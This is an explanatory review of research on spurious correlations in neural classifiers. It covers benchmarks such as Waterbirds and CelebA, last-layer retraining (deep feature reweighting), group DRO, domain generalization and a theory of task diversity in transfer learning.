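# Pretrained features and spurious correlations: whether networks learn the features they need

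## Core features, spurious features and the two parts of a classifier

A spurious correlation is a pattern that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train image classifiers, contains many of them. Most of its butterfly pictures also show flowers, and most of its pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show the person who caught it. A neural network trained on these pictures can score well by recognising flowers and anglers, but may then do badly on a butterfly on a brick wall. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, mention a medical case in which networks meant to detect pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the chest X-rays.

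Here, a feature is a property of the input that a network can represent internally, such as "water in the background". A core feature determines the label and stays predictive when the data change. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. When a network fails on the butterfly on the wall, it may never have learned what a butterfly looks like, or it may have learned this but still based its prediction on the absence of flowers. The wrong prediction looks the same in both cases, but the two problems need very different fixes.

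### Waterbirds

Much of the research on this question uses a data set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took bird photographs from an existing collection sorted by species and labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, while the remaining 5% of each are on the opposite background. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one.

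The 4,795 training images divide as follows:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Kirichenko and colleagues give the same four numbers in their text but with the groups the other way round, which makes waterbirds on water the largest group. This looks like a mistake, because Sagawa and colleagues, who made the data, give waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images. The full breakdown in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) agrees with Sagawa and colleagues.

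In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, which makes it easier to measure performance on the combinations that are rare in training. Sagawa and colleagues point out that someone with an ordinary data set would probably split off validation data at random, leaving it with the same skew as the training data. Some of the labels in Waterbirds are also wrong. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, but use the uncorrected version, as other researchers do.

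### Standard training and worst-group accuracy

Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), chooses the network's weights θ so as to minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction for image xᵢ gets further from its label yᵢ. Nothing in the formula prevents bias. The 56 waterbirds on land supply only about 1.2% of the terms, and a classifier that used only the background would get 95% of the training images right (4,555 of 4,795).

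The failure is visible only when accuracy is measured separately for each group. A group consists of the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. On Waterbirds, the majority groups are the two in which the background predicts the correct label, and the other two are the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy on any group. It is zero for the classifier that uses only the background.

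Real networks fall somewhere in between. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a common image network, that had already been trained on ImageNet (this earlier stage is called pretraining), and trained it further on Waterbirds in the standard way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, and 60.0% on the worst group. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. So the network had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked reliably on new ones.

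The 60% figure evidently depends a good deal on training settings. With the same architecture and the same kind of pretraining, Izmailov and colleagues got 68.8% from standard training and Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9%. A difference of a few points between methods from different papers may therefore be due to training settings rather than the methods themselves.

### The other benchmarks

Three more data sets recur throughout the literature.

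CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender, since 94% of the blond people are women. Gender is mainly useful for identifying people who are not blond, because 98% of the men in the training set are not blond, while only about a quarter of the women are blond.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. About 76% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions, apparently because the crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often added one to make a contradiction.

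CivilComments consists of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The spurious feature is a mention of a demographic identity, such as a gender, a race or a religion. Its correlation with toxicity is much weaker than the spurious correlations in the other data sets. In Hill and colleagues' breakdown, 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of those that do not. The data set has two versions. One merges all the identities into a single yes-or-no feature, and the other keeps eight identities separate and takes the worst result over sixteen overlapping groups.

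The table gives results for standard training. The accuracies for the first three data sets come from Sagawa and colleagues. Those for CivilComments come from Kirichenko and colleagues, who used the version with sixteen groups, but the smallest group in the last row is from the merged version.

| Data set | Smallest training group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 waterbirds on land, of 4,795 images | 97.3% | 60.0% |
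| CelebA | 1,387 blond men, of 162,770 images | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 entailments with a negation word, of 206,175 pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| CivilComments | 12,731 toxic comments without an identity, of 269,038 comments | 92.1% | 55.6% |

Some biased data sets do not follow this pattern. Izmailov and colleagues also use WILDS-FMOW, a set of satellite images showing 62 kinds of building and land use. Its groups are regions of the world, and the difficulty is that some regions supply few images. They also use CXR-14, a set of chest X-rays, to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Many of the patients with pneumothorax have already been treated with a chest drain, and networks learn to look for the drain. But as far as anyone knows, the data contain no healthy patient with a drain, so a drain is good evidence of the disease. The aim is to detect pneumothorax in patients who do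 not have a drain yet, which does not require the network to ignore drains. Both sets also look very little like ImageNet photographs, so a network cannot simply reuse what it learned from ImageNet.

### Feature extractor and head

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The feature extractor e is all the layers except the last, and it turns an input x into a vector e(x). The head h is the last layer. It is linear, meaning that for each class it multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The whole classifier is h(e(x)).

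Splitting the classifier in this way lets researchers test what the extractor has learned. They freeze the extractor, run labelled examples through it, and fit a new linear classifier to its output vectors. If this classifier can predict a feature, the feature is linearly decodable. Izmailov and colleagues judge an extractor by how accurately they can decode the core features from it. They test for spurious features the same way, by fitting a classifier to predict, for example, the background instead of the bird.

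A feature can be decodable from the vector even if the network's own head does not use it. The vector might also contain a feature in a form that a deeper classifier could extract but a linear one could not. A network with a linear head cannot use such a feature unless the extractor changes.

### A head that weights badly and a feature that is missing

A toy version of Waterbirds makes the difference exact. Suppose the extractor's vector has just two entries. The core entry z_c is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the spurious entry z_s is +1 for water and −1 for land. The head computes the score

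w_c·z_c + w_s·z_s

and the classifier answers "waterbird" if the score is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. Here are the scores under two different heads:

| Image | z_c | z_s | Weights (1, 2) | Weights (2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 | −1, wrong | 1.5 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 | 1, wrong | −1.5 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2.5 |

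With weights (1, 2), the classifier gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong, so it scores 95% on data with the Waterbirds split and 0% on the worst group. With (2, 0.5) it gets everything right, as it does with any head where w_c is larger than the absolute value of w_s. The extractor is the same in both columns, so the first classifier's errors come only from its head, and changing the two weights is enough to correct them.

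Now suppose that the extractor does not supply z_c. A waterbird on land and a landbird on land then produce the same vector, so any head, whatever its weights or complexity, gives both the same answer and is wrong about one of them. This is a missing feature, and fixing it requires changing the extractor or its training data.

In practice, an extractor can also represent a feature imperfectly. If z_c has the wrong sign for a random fifth of the images in each group, the highest worst-group accuracy any head can achieve is 80%, which it reaches by following z_c. Izmailov and colleagues accordingly describe worst-group performance as depending on how well the extractor represents the core features and how much weight the last layer gives them. Worst-group accuracy alone is not enough to tell which of these caused a low score.

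Any linear head adds up weighted entries, but the toy model also assumes that the resulting score separates into a part for the bird and a part for the background. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this is roughly true on Waterbirds, where the scores for a full image are close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

The toy example does not explain why training would produce a head like (1, 2), and with features this clean, it should not. Under the usual logistic loss and a 95/5 split, the average loss is about 0.112 for (1, 2) and 0.085 for (2, 0.5), so standard training should lead to the good head over the bad one. Real networks must rely on the background because of something the toy example leaves out. Perhaps their extractors detect the bird less reliably than the background. Or perhaps a large network fits the few images with mismatched backgrounds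 one by one, as the perfect training accuracy suggests, after which those images add almost nothing to the loss and no longer correct the weights.

### What researchers assumed before 2022

Until 2022, most work on the problem targeted the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues write that earlier work often linked poor robustness to the quality of the learned representation, and suggested that the entire model needs careful training to avoid spurious features.

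The leading method of this kind was group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large networks. It minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss, rather than the average loss, so it needs a group label for every training example. With ordinary settings it did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which stayed at 41.1%. A large network can bring the training loss close to zero in every group, which leaves the method almost nothing to reduce. Worst-group accuracy rose to between 86% and 89% only when the researchers stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a far stronger penalty on large weights or by ending training after a single pass over the images. Other methods had no group labels for the training data, so they used one network to guess which examples belonged to the minority,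 then trained another with extra weight on those examples.

All of these methods change the extractor and the head together, so their success could not show that the extractor had been at fault. A better head might account for some or all of the gain.

Three views have since emerged. The first is that the fault lies in the head, because standard training usually does learn the core features, in many cases thanks to broad pretraining, and refitting the last layer on balanced data (deep feature reweighting) is mostly enough. The second is that diversity is decisive, because the features an extractor learns depend on the variety of its data and training runs, and the head can only choose among those features. The third is that training leaves out needed features more often than the usual benchmarks suggest, because networks tend to learn easy features first or to learn only those (simplicity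 bias).

Last-layer retraining assumes that networks learn both core and spurious features during standard training. Hill and colleagues, who work on the method themselves, write that this assumption still lacks any substantial theoretical justification.

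## The view that the fault lies in the head

Two groups of researchers reached this view independently in 2022. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote that standard training usually produces good enough features, and that the trouble lies "in the weights assigned to these features". They made the claim even for networks that had never seen a minority example, and presented it as contrary to recent findings in which networks had ignored the core feature when an easier one was available. They claimed only that the features are good enough to match the best methods of the time on the usual benchmarks once the last layer has new weights, not that the features could not be improved.

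Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, started from a different problem, domain generalization, in which a classifier is trained on several kinds of data (say photographs, cartoons and paintings) and must then work on a new kind, such as sketches. Networks tend to do badly at this. The researchers asked whether this happens because networks learn the wrong features, or because they learn good features but a linear classifier that does not carry over to new kinds of data. As far as they knew, nobody had tested this directly. They concluded that the features may already be sufficient and that the main bottleneck is learning the linear classifier.

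Kirichenko and colleagues discuss two forerunners of last-layer retraining. Kang and colleagues (2019) worked on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many examples and most have few. They retrained the last layer on the training data, sampling every class equally often. Menon and colleagues (2020) studied a problem closer to the present one, bias against subgroups. To correct it, they refitted the classifier or shifted its decision threshold, using part of the training data.

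Kang's recipe has to balance groups rather than classes to work against spurious correlations. When Kirichenko and colleagues applied it unchanged to Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 74.5% and 52.9%, compared with 74.9% and 46.9% for standard training. On Waterbirds, drawing waterbirds and landbirds equally often still leaves 95% of the waterbirds on water, so the background remains just as good a clue.

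### Why a head would overweight the background

The toy version of Waterbirds does not explain why training should produce a head that follows the background when the extractor represents the bird well. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) addresses this question and identifies two kinds of explanation in earlier work. In one, the core feature only partly predicts the label, so the spurious feature adds information. In the other, both features predict the label perfectly, but the spurious one is easier to learn. Neither explains why classifiers also rely on spurious features in tasks where the core feature determines the label, a linear classifier can use it, and the spurious feature is sometimes wrong.

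Their analysis uses the max-margin classifier. There are usually many heads that classify every training example correctly. Among those that give each example a score of at least 1 in the right direction, the max-margin head has the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. It matters because gradient descent on the logistic loss, if it runs long enough on linearly separable data, ends up with a head that points in the same direction.

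On the toy version of Waterbirds, with its two entries of +1 or −1, this head ignores the background. The majority examples require w_c + w_s ≥ 1 and the minority examples require w_c − w_s ≥ 1. Adding the two gives w_c ≥ 1, so the smallest weights that work are (1, 0). All the examples sit on four points, and the max-margin head depends on which points occur, not how often, so the majority's 95% share of the examples has no effect.

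Real images do not sit on four points. Each picture has its own vector, and in a large network the vector has enough entries to let the head fit pictures one by one. A small numerical example shows what this changes. Take 100 training images, 95 with a matching background and 5 without. Each vector has a core entry of ±0.1, a spurious entry of ±1, and one private entry that is 1 for that image and 0 for all the others. The core entry is still enough by itself, since a weight of 10 on it gives every image a score of exactly 1 in the right direction. But the square of that weight is 100, and the max-margin head gets by with a sum of squares of about 16.5:

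| Part of the vector | Weight in the max-margin head | Contribution to the score, majority image | Contribution to the score, minority image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core entry | 1.65 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Spurious entry | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.74 |
| Private entry | 0.09 (majority), 1.58 (minority), in size | 0.09 | 1.58 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.00 (rounded) |

This head classifies all 100 training images correctly. But the private entries contribute nothing on a new image, so a new waterbird on land scores 0.17 − 0.74 = −0.58 (computed before rounding) and is classified as a landbird. Using the background helps satisfy 95 requirements at once with little total weight, and the five exceptions are few enough to memorise. If the same 100 images were split evenly between matching and mismatched backgrounds, the max-margin head would put a weight of 5 on the core entry and none on the background, and would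 classify every new image correctly.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this sort of imbalance a geometric skew. They also describe a statistical skew, which affects classifiers whose training stops after a finite time. They showed the effect on real images of handwritten digits, with the first five digits as one class and the last five as the other. They added a spurious entry to imitate a background colour. As they raised the correlation in the training data from none to total, the max-margin classifier did progressively worse on test data with the correlation reversed.

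The argument is about a linear classifier on fixed vectors, whereas the extractor in an actual network changes throughout training. The argument shows how a bad head can end up on a good extractor, but it takes an experiment to tell whether this happened in a given network.

### Birds without backgrounds

In one such experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues made several versions of Waterbirds that differ in how often the background matches the bird, and trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each in the standard way. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

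| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background. On ordinary images it classified only 38.4% of its worst group correctly, but with grey backgrounds it reached 94%, almost as much as a network trained only on grey-background images. The head was the same in both tests, so it did give the bird some weight, but the background outweighed the bird when the two conflicted.

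The same thing happened when the task was to name the background and the bird was the spurious feature. A network trained at 100% correlation scored 36.1% on its worst group, and 92.7% after the researchers removed the birds. This is evidence against the common idea that networks are especially prone to relying on backgrounds.

Two things limit what the grey images can show. The network in the last row could not have learned any correlation with the background, because it was never exposed to one, yet its accuracy still dropped to 75.2% on ordinary images. Unfamiliar surroundings alone can evidently lower accuracy by about twenty points, so low accuracy on ordinary images doesn't measure only learned bias. Also, a network that recognises a bird on its own may represent it less clearly against a forest. Testing this requires fitting a new head to ordinary images.

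### Deep feature reweighting, step by step

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does this. In the version that Kirichenko and colleagues recommend, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Train the whole network on the biased training data in the standard way. This step needs no group labels.
2. Throw away the head and freeze the extractor.
3. Run held-out images with known groups through the extractor and store the resulting vectors. Rescale each entry to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that entries with small values are not at a disadvantage.
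4. Build a balanced set. Keep every example of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
5. Fit a new head to this set by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with different random draws, ten in all, and average the weights of the ten heads.

For a task with two classes, the fifth step minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ · Σ |wⱼ|

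where zᵢ is the rescaled vector of example i, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), w and b are the weights and offset of the new head, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty on absolute values tends to push many weights to exactly zero, so the new head drops most entries of the vector. This is useful because data are scarce. On Waterbirds the head has 2,048 entries to weigh and about 500 images to learn from. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy there was 87.7% instead of 92.9%, and on CelebA it was 86.0% instead of 88.3%.

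The strength λ is the only setting to tune. The researchers fitted heads on half of the validation data, chose the λ that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on all the validation data. Averaging heads also helps, mainly on CelebA, where a single head reached 85% and the average of three reached 88.6%. The heads are fitted on data from outside the training set because the extractor has already fitted the training examples, and their vectors no longer resemble those of new images.

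Once the vectors exist, the only remaining step is ordinary logistic regression, which took minutes on one graphics processor even for 1.2 million images.

### Results on the benchmarks

Group DRO was the natural baseline, since in 2022 it had the best results on several of these benchmarks. In practice it uses a softer version of the worst-group loss, shifting weight during training towards examples from the groups that are doing worst. The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues reported.

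| Data set | Standard training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

A new last layer thus closes most of the gap, and on two of the four data sets it does slightly better than group DRO. It also lowers average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments, though hardly at all on MultiNLI. Some loss is to be expected, because these averages weight the groups by their share of the training data, where the spurious feature is informative.

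The comparison with group DRO is not quite equal. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, whereas DFR needs them only for the validation set. But DFR fits its head to the validation examples, while group DRO uses them only to choose settings. A fairer comparison is with Spread Spurious Attribute, which uses the group labels of the validation set to predict those of the training set, and so works from the same information as DFR. It scored 89.0%, 89.8%, 76.6% and 69.9% on the four data sets in the order of the table, which is lower than DFR on Waterbirds and (barely) CivilComments and higher on the other two.

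The extractor learned in the biased training seems to contribute to DFR's accuracy, along with the balanced data. A whole ImageNet network fine-tuned on the balanced validation images, without the biased training, reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, which is respectable but below DFR. Retraining more layers after the biased training did not help either. Accuracy was 90.7% and 83.0% when the last block of layers was reset and retrained along with the head, and 35.6% and 77.8% when all layers were. With so few balanced images, it is better to leave the extractor unchanged, though retraining it on a large balanced set might well improve it.

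Two further results probably give the view its strongest support. In the first, the researchers trained networks on Waterbirds with eight combinations of settings. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before the change of head and from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards, so the worst classifier had an extractor almost as good as the best classifier's.

In the other, they removed the minority groups from the data on which the extractor trained, and afterwards fitted the new head to a balanced part of the full training set:

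| Data set | Network trained without minority groups | Same extractor, new head |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| CivilComments | 8.4% | 66.5% |

On CelebA, an extractor trained without any images of blond men still produced vectors from which a linear head could tell blond men from other men. The head needs such exceptions in its training data, but the extractor seems able to represent the core feature without them.

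All of these networks began from pretrained weights, which made a very large difference on Waterbirds and a much smaller one on CelebA, so the results do not establish where the core features came from. A new head also did not recover the core feature well in artificial images that pair an easy digit with a harder object, when the correlation was total and the object was much harder to learn than the digit.

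### What group DRO changes in a network

It was still unclear whether group DRO succeeded because it learned better features or because it learned a better head. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. If group DRO learns better features, its networks should still outperform the others after every network is given a new head trained on the same balanced data.

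Once the networks had new heads, no method kept an advantage of more than 1–2% over standard training on any of the data sets. The methods tested included group DRO and simpler ones that weight the loss according to the size of each group or class. On Waterbirds, standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, while group DRO, stopped at its best point on the validation data, gave 90.6%. With new heads, standard training reached 91.1% and group DRO 90%.

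They then looked at many runs of group DRO. A new head could not improve the best runs on any data set except the satellite images, where the validation images, like the test images, date from later years than the training images. The heads of these runs were therefore already close to the best available for their features. Runs that continued to the end of training often performed poorly, and a new head improved them a lot. Early stopping, on which group DRO depends heavily, therefore mainly keeps the head from getting worse. Late in training the network may put more weight on the spurious feature, but the core feature remains in the vector.

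Much the same holds for weight decay, a penalty on large weights throughout the network. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the worst results before the head was changed, about five points below the best, and the best results afterwards. The satellite images were again an exception, and some weight decay did improve the features there.

This is good evidence about how group DRO works, and it makes the success of such methods a poor argument that the extractor is at fault. It is weaker evidence that the features are as good as they can be. The networks compared had the same architecture and pretraining, both of which had a large effect on feature quality in other experiments by Izmailov and colleagues. The methods may have performed equally well because the shared architecture and pretraining limited them all. Izmailov and colleagues leave open whether any training method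 can do much better than standard training from the same starting point.

### A head that has seen the new domain

Spurious-correlation benchmarks contain a few examples of every group. Domain generalization is harder because the training data include nothing from the test domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the training domains of several standard benchmarks and froze the feature extractor. They then fitted a linear head to images from all the domains, including the test domain. They call this step "cheating" because domain generalization forbids training on the test domain, but they tested the head on images that weren't used for training.

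They compared this head with two alternatives. The first was standard training with heavy regularization, the state of the art without access to the test domain. The second was a complete network trained on all the domains from the start, an ideal case with no shift between training and test. If standard training on the other domains had failed to produce features that work in the new one, the cheating head should have done little better than the state of the art and much worse than the ideal network.

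It improved on the state of the art by roughly 10–15%. In most cases it performed about as well as the ideal network, and sometimes better, but on a few domains it fell short by about 5%.

A possible objection is that a linear classifier can fit almost anything when its input vector has very many entries, whatever the extractor has learned. The researchers tested this by giving the cheating head features from a pretrained network they had not fine-tuned, and it no longer reliably performed well. Fine-tuning on the other domains must therefore have contributed features that were useful in the new one.

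The experiment also tested invariant risk minimization, a method for making whole networks robust that looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. Earlier researchers had used it to train the whole network on DomainNet, one of the benchmarks, and found it 5–10% worse than standard training on some domains. When Rosenfeld and colleagues used it only to fit a head on frozen features, it beat ordinary logistic regression on five of the six domains. They infer that when such methods work, it is most likely because they find a better linear classifier, which agrees with what Izmailov and colleagues found for group DRO.

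To find a good head without access to the test domain, Rosenfeld and colleagues developed Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE). It transforms the vectors of each training domain so that they have mean zero and uncorrelated entries of equal variance, then fits one head to all the domains. A constraint makes the average vector of each domain count equally for every class, so that a shift of the whole domain does not favour any class. For a new domain, whose spread is unknown, DARE uses the average of the adjustments from the training domains.

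On the four domains of Office-Home, a benchmark of everyday objects, DARE reached 64.7%, 55.4%, 77.5% and 79.2%, compared with 61.4%, 52.1%, 74.6% and 75.8% for an ordinary head on the same features. On one domain of another benchmark it did worse than the ordinary head, 62.5% against 66.1%. The Office-Home gains of about three points were far smaller than the gains from access to the test domain. If the features are already there, getting most of their value requires labelled examples from the new domain.

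Rosenfeld and colleagues caution that a set of features can be sufficient for accurate predictions without corresponding to anything meaningful, such as the shape of an object. A linear head that works well in a new domain is evidence that the vector contains useful information, which need not be a core feature that a person would recognise.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet networks

The benchmarks above are small or artificial. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried to correct biases in ordinary ImageNet networks by changing only the last layer, but they found limits to this approach.

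They first tested backgrounds, using a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and segmented objects, so that any object can be placed on any background. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with a head fitted to normal images correctly classified 92% of objects on black backgrounds but only 86% on random ones. As with the waterbirds, the network evidently had the features for recognising the object. A head fitted to images with random backgrounds did better on black backgrounds, random backgrounds and even backgrounds made from paintings. It lost some accuracy on normal images, where the background is a legitimate clue.

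The change was moderate. When the researchers swapped the background of each test image for seven others, the prediction stayed the same 92.4% of the time with the new head, up from 87.5%. When they mixed objects and backgrounds at random, the classifier named the class of the background instead of the object 11.2% of the time, down from 14.8%. The new head still made this error even though the background did not help predict the class in its training data.

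Reliance on texture was harder to correct. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2018 that ImageNet networks, unlike people, tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. A network's shape bias is the share of such pictures it classifies by shape. To raise it, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on stylized ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer has removed the original textures. Kirichenko and colleagues asked how much of this increase a new head could produce on an extractor trained only on normal ImageNet.

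| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on normal ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet network | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| New head, fitted to normal and stylized images | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| New head, fitted to stylized images | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Whole network trained on normal and stylized images | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Whole network trained on stylized images | 81.4% | 60.3% |

When the training data still includes normal images, a new head achieves most of the shape bias that full training does (30.6% against 34.7%). Results for another network from Geirhos and colleagues also suggest that the head matters. This network was trained on both kinds of images and then again on normal ones, and its shape bias was only 20.5%, slightly below that of the standard network. Yet it had the highest ImageNet accuracy of all the networks (76.8%) and transferred better to segmentation, the task of outlining objects.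 Kirichenko and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned better shape features but that its last layer gave them too little weight.

With stylized images alone, however, full training raises the shape bias to 81.4%, while a new head fitted to the same images reaches only 34.0%. The head had 1.2 million examples, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the gap. More likely, the standard extractor lacks much of the shape information that the fully trained network uses, or holds it in a form that a linear head cannot use. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that anyone who wants the highest possible shape bias should still train the whole network.

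## The view that diversity of data and training runs decides which features exist

Adding a new head to a standard ImageNet network could not give it the shape bias of a network trained on stylized images. Some researchers see such gaps as the normal result of training a network once, on one task. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2022) argue that a network accumulates features only to the extent that they improve performance on the training task. It may never retain a feature that adds nothing to that performance, even if the feature would be the best one for other data.

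Their remedy is a rich representation, an extractor that holds many useful features, including some that its own training task did not need. They build one by combining several training runs. Their earlier paper with Lopez-Paz, *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022), proposed a method that steers each run away from the features of earlier ones.

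### Why one run may drop a useful feature

Zhang and Bottou define the content of an extractor by what a linear head can do with it. For a set of features Φ and a distribution P of labelled examples, let

C_P(Φ) = the lowest average loss on P that any linear head can reach using Φ

A feature set Φ₁ contains information that Φ₂ lacks if adding Φ₁ to Φ₂ lowers this loss, that is, if C_P(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) < C_P(Φ₂). If two training runs each find features that reach the lowest loss any extractor could achieve on P, combining the two sets cannot lower the loss further, so by this definition neither run has learned anything that the other lacks.

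This equivalence holds only on P. If the background in Waterbirds always matched the bird, one run could learn only the bird and another only the background. Both would classify every image from this distribution correctly, so joining their features would not improve accuracy on it. On test images with random backgrounds, the run that learned the background would do no better than guessing, but a head on the joined features could still classify every image correctly.

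The idealised argument predicts that training drops redundant features, and the core feature is redundant only when something else predicts the label equally well. If the background matches the bird in only 95% of images, using the bird still lowers the loss, so a run that truly minimised the average loss would keep that feature. Real networks may keep the core feature even when it is redundant. Kirichenko and colleagues' networks still recognised birds on grey backgrounds after training on data where the background always matched, though they had started from pretrained weights.

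Zhang and Bottou also tested whether ordinary training removes redundant features. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then froze the extractor and fitted a linear head for CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. With weight decay, which penalizes large weights, accuracy was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and 29.2% on CIFAR-100. Without it, accuracy was 91.4% and 49.7%. Weight decay thus improved the network on its own task but removed much of what the other task needed. When they transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 instead, leaving out weight decay gained only three points, perhaps because telling a hundred classes apart already requires more features.

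In another experiment, Zhang and Bottou saved a network at five points during a single run with a large step size. They joined the five feature vectors and used them to learn new classes from one or five examples per class. The five snapshots did about as well as five separate runs and much better than the best single snapshot. Compressing them into one network of the original size gave a similar result, so the longer vector does not explain the gain. Zhang and Bottou conclude that networks learn diverse features during training and then lose them.

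### The task-diversity theorem

In *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) give a condition under which the training tasks are varied enough. They assume that all tasks share one true representation, which turns an input with d entries into k features. Each task j has its own head, which in the simplest case is a vector of k weights, αⱼ.

Learning has two stages. In the first, the learner receives n examples from each of t source tasks and jointly fits one shared extractor and a separate head for each task. In the second, it freezes the extractor and fits a new head to m examples of a new task, much as in last-layer retraining.

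Whether this works for every new task depends on how the source heads are spread over the k directions. The measure is their covariance matrix (without subtracting the mean),

(1/t) · Σ αⱼαⱼᵀ

and in particular its smallest eigenvalue, ν. This number is the average squared weight that the source heads give to whichever direction they use least. If ν is above zero, the heads span all k directions. For logistic regression on a linear representation, the extra error on the new task, compared with the best possible predictor, is then at most of the order of

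(1/ν) · (√(dk²/(nt)) + √(k/n)) + √(k/m)

ignoring logarithmic factors. The part multiplied by 1/ν is the cost of an imperfect extractor, and it shrinks as the source data grow. The last part is the cost of learning the new head. Learning the new task from scratch has a bound of the order of √(d/m), so with 10,000 inputs and 10 features, a good extractor reduces the number of new examples needed by a factor of about a thousand.

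Suppose k = 2, where direction 1 is the background and direction 2 is the bird. If every source task is about backgrounds, every source head is (1, 0). The covariance matrix then has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero. An extractor that gets the background right but puts noise in its second entry fits all the source tasks as well as the true representation does, and more source data of the same kind would not help distinguish the two. The theorem gives no guarantee for a new task of classifying birds, which has head (0, 1).

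| Source heads | ν | Factor 1/ν |
|---|---|---|
| All (1, 0) | 0 | no guarantee |
| All (1, 1) | 0 | no guarantee |
| 99% (1, 0) and 1% (0, 1) | 0.01 | 100 |
| Half (1, 0) and half (0, 1) | 0.5 | 2 |

The second row resembles a spurious correlation. Every task uses both features in the same proportion, so an extractor that supplies only their sum is good enough for all of them. The third row has a guarantee, but its factor is fifty times as large as the last row's. Because the error falls with the square root of n, the third row would need about 2,500 times as many examples per source task to match the last row's bound on the error due to the extractor.

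The theorem makes strong assumptions. The inputs must come from the same distribution in every task, so that only the labelling rule changes. The true representation and heads must be among those the learner can choose, and the learner must find the best fit to the training data. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave fine-tuning of the extractor to future work.

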